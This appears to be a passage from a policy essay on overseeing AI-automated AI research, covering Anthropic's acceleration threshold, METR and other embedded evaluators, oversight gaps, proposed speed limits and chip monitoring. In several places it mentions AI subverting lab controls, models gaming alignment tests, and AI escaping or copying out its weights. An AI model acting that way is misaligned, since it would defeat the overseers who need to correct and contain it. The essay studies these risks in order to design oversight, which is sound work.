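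None of these remedies would work if the research loop spread across a network of truly independent specialists, each below the limit and none controlled by another. Regulators could not fix that problem by looking harder for a hidden owner.

### Danger outside the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread. Models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and a rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year would not cover most of their developers. Capabilities could spread this way if the design in the example above leaked. A small company might then train a model like the second one for $15 million, and neither the spending trigger nor California's computing threshold would apply.

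They answer that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as deception during training. Society would also need to understand those systems to prepare for what smaller developers might later have. They therefore defend company regulation as necessary but concede that it would not be sufficient.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. If only a few smaller companies could build a certain kind of dangerous system, a second set of company rules might cover them, but probably not for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening essential infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier AI. California's legislators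 acknowledged the same gap in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The EU's approach has an advantage here because the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of its cost or developer. But the Commission must first learn that the model exists and test it, which is far easier with a few large labs than with hundreds of small developers.

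## Can the research process and its supply chain be overseen directly?

A rule that takes effect when a lab releases a model does not cover a model that stays inside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. The article also reports that the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. A test of the finished product would probably have missed this problem.

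### Overseeing a process

Research has no final stage at which an inspector can approve or reject it, as a product can have before it is sold, so oversight has to continue while the work goes on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control what it produces. A manager who could block an agent's changes but approves them all without understanding any of them does not have oversight, and neither does an outside expert who understands the changes but cannot stop them.

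They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a lab needs and the oversight it achieves. Suppose a lab's agents propose 1,000 changes to its training code each week, and 200 are risky enough to need careful human review. The staff have time for 150 reviews but do only 100 because of other deadlines, which leaves a gap of 100. If the agents propose twice as many changes and the same share are risky, 400 will need review, and the gap will grow to 300 if the staff still do 100.

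Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. They also free researchers' time for checking, though a lab in a race may prefer to spend that time on its next model. Only data from inside the labs can show which effect is larger.

### What labs could report

Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify what a lab has to measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring labs to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published six months earlier, offers 14 metrics that could cover much of what those reports would include.

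| Indicator | What Chan and colleagues want reported | Related metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Share of research contributions made by AI | Researchers' use of time, staff surveys | Many small contributions can outweigh one important decision |
| Pace of progress | Gains in the efficiency of algorithms | Tests of AI on research tasks | Models reach the top of the scale |
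| Division of spending | Amounts for staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Number of researchers, division of computing power, capital's share of spending | Prices change |
| Internal deployment | How the lab decides to widen internal use, and who supervises it | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, lists of agents' permissions | Staff may not follow the written rules |
| Incidents | Incidents involving internal AI | Attempts by AI to subvert the lab's controls, errors that got past review | Fewer reports may mean worse detection |

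The earlier paper mostly recommends that labs start tracking these things voluntarily and that governments build confidential reporting systems. It also recommends comparing how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other research. That comparison matters for takeoff because a lab whose safety work lags has less reason to trust each new model with the next round of research.

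Spending is the easiest item for an outsider to verify, since an auditor can check payrolls and cloud bills. But it is only indirect evidence of automation. If a lab spends $4 billion on computing power and $1 billion on researchers, capital's share of that spending is 80%. A 50% rise in the price of chips would raise that share to 86%, even if AI did no more of the work.

The extent of automation is closer to what regulators want to know, but its measurement depends on how the lab classifies its work. An auditor could check the lab's percentages by reclassifying a random sample of tasks. The pace of progress is getting harder to track, as Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November 2026 update. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For example, if a lab uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its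 AI's work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable AI, already includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 treats the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the rate of the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more chips or other inputs. The threshold applies to the company's overall progress, regardless of which model does the work or whether outsiders can use that model.

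Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speedup from AI, but put it below a factor of two. METR read a private version of it. Brinsa describes its central estimate as just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

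METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who had read METR's published findings, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

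Nobody can measure the difference between progress that is 1.97 times as fast and progress that is twice as fast. The confidence interval around METR's own estimate of the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a lab could stay below a sharp threshold for months by choosing a favourable estimate. The result also depends on the baseline. If scores now rise by 27 points a year, progress is 2.0 times as fast as a baseline of 13.5 points a year but only 1.8 times as fast as a baseline of 15.

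Counting expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because the lab can act before the acceleration arrives. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score. A lab could partly solve this by giving its forecasts to an evaluator, who could later compare them with the results.

METR (2026) had found more basic faults in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show it. A survey of staff had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By August, models were scoring so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the tests were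 no longer informative, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

### Evaluators inside the lab

METR has gradually moved from testing single models to assessing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. That risk depends on a company's monitoring and permissions as well as its models, so two labs with the same model could deserve different ratings.

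Company assessments need far more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's August report using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. According to the Japanese-language article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Internal Access* (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space, and that it would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis.

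Chan and colleagues compare such evaluators to the inspectors that American regulators station at nuclear power plants and to government bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that METR has too few staff, that they have social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. METR has criticised both of Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence of independent judgement, but this does not answer the objection about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad review.

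What evaluators examine matters as much as who employs them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. If a lab claimed to monitor every agent that can start a training run, an evaluator could pick 500 runs at random and look for the monitoring records.

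Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. This approach partly answers that objection, since an evaluator can still check whether a lab keeps a narrow promise about monitoring. But a lab could keep every such promise and remain dangerous, because nobody yet knows which promises would be enough.

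On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The term "embedded evaluator" can therefore cover quite different powers, so a law that used the term would have to list the powers evaluators get.

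### Secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish their conclusions. But METR could not show readers most of the evidence behind its main findings, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. METR also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

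Arrow's problem also applies here, because a lab cannot prove to the public that a new method has sped up its research without giving some of the method away. Labs could instead report to the government in confidence, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments might combine the figures into industry-wide totals. This would protect secrets but could hide a takeoff at one lab. If four labs progressed 1.5 times as fast as before and a fifth progressed 4 times as fast, the average would be 2. Officials would need each lab's figure, even if the public saw only the average.

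### A speed limit

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that labs must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

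Under the speed limit that Anthropic CEO Amodei has outlined, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The effect of a wait depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. Suppose a lab cannot start building a model until the previous one is allowed to help.

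| Time needed to build a model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A fixed wait therefore has more effect in a faster takeoff, whereas a threshold based on training compute has less. But a lab could make progress during the wait, contrary to the table's assumption, by starting the next model with help from the old one or by improving the old model's scaffold.

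The proposal also needs a definition of "much stronger". If a law applied only to models at least 10% better than their predecessors, a lab could almost double its capability through eight successive improvements of 9% without ever having to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would close that loophole. The law would still need a test that measures skill at AI research and leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

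Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as helping to build the next model. Writing training code and generating training data clearly count, but a lab also needs to give the new model realistic research tasks during the wait to test whether it is safe. Embedded evaluators could check the computer logs to see which model ran each job and whether anyone used its output in the next model. A regulator outside the company would have to trust the lab's account of this.

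### Cost and capture

Slower research delays whatever benefits AI would bring, including medical treatments, and Chan and colleagues list this among the downsides that governments should weigh. How much a delay harms the lab depends largely on what its rivals do. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these measures. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not seem to think that the delays would be ruinous.

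Others suspect that a leading lab would gain from rules it helped to write. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects, but on the grounds that the AI industry should not be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

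Some of Amodei's terms would be odd choices for a company seeking lenient treatment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and thinks obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. But strict rules can still favour a leader. If every lab had to wait whenever a new model was much stronger than its own previous one, a follower that made a large leap would have to wait even if it was only catching up. If new models were instead compared with the best model at any lab, only labs at the frontier would have to wait. That rule would be much harder to describe as protection for Anthropic, but regulators would need to know how good every lab's unreleased models were.

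Chan and colleagues warn that government officials could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one they favour. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, though several generations of models could be developed before a court case ended.

### A ban on self-improvement

Reason reported in November 2026 that US Representative Greg Casar considered a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

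The effect of a ban depends largely on how it defines the term. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. No lab has such a system yet, and a lab could avoid a ban on one indefinitely by keeping one person to approve the final step. But a ban on any AI contribution to better AI would outlaw most current research at the leading labs and much ordinary programming elsewhere.

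The words "its own successor" create another gap. Two labs could each use the other's model to build their next one. Neither model would be building its own successor, but the feedback loop would run through both companies.

A workable ban might instead reserve certain decisions for people, such as what to research, when to start a large training run and when to give a new model more permissions. In practice, this would be more a requirement for human oversight than a ban on self-improvement. Inspectors could check who had signed each decision, but a signature is weak evidence of careful review. A researcher who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An evaluator could plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

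### Watching the chips

Large data centres are easier to find than secret algorithms because they need a great deal of electricity. Labs also rent much of their computing power, so cloud companies have their own records of what each lab uses. A regulator could compare those records with the lab's reports. If a lab claimed to have used 100,000 chips but its suppliers had billed it for 150,000, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference.

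Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, with plans for responding to incidents. One option would be to pause a particular research job without shutting down the whole site, which might also be serving customers. They also suggest that labs run some tests on computers disconnected from outside networks, so that an AI could not escape or copy out its weights.

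Somebody has to identify the right job before it can be paused. A cloud company may see that a lab is running a model on 10,000 chips without knowing whether the model is designing its successor or answering customers' questions. A closer look would give the cloud company access to the lab's research. SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic and owns a rival lab, so Anthropic would have good reason to refuse. An independent inspector would be a better choice. So would equipment that reported the type of job without revealing its contents, if engineers could make it hard to fool.

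Monitoring hardware may be more useful between countries, because counting chips exposes less to a foreign inspector than access to a lab's code would. Amodei supports both coordinating with China on safety and limiting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain China. But controlling who can get chips does not show what an American lab is doing with the ones it already has.

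They also miss gains from software. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a lab can run three times as many AI researchers on the same chips and the same electricity. To hold that workforce constant, a regulator would have to cut the lab's chips by two-thirds every year. If progress were ten times as fast, it would have to make that cut about every five weeks. A fixed limit on chips would work much better if new ideas had to be tested near frontier scale, because more efficient AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments. If small experiments were enough, a regulator who watched only the data centre could miss most of the acceleration.
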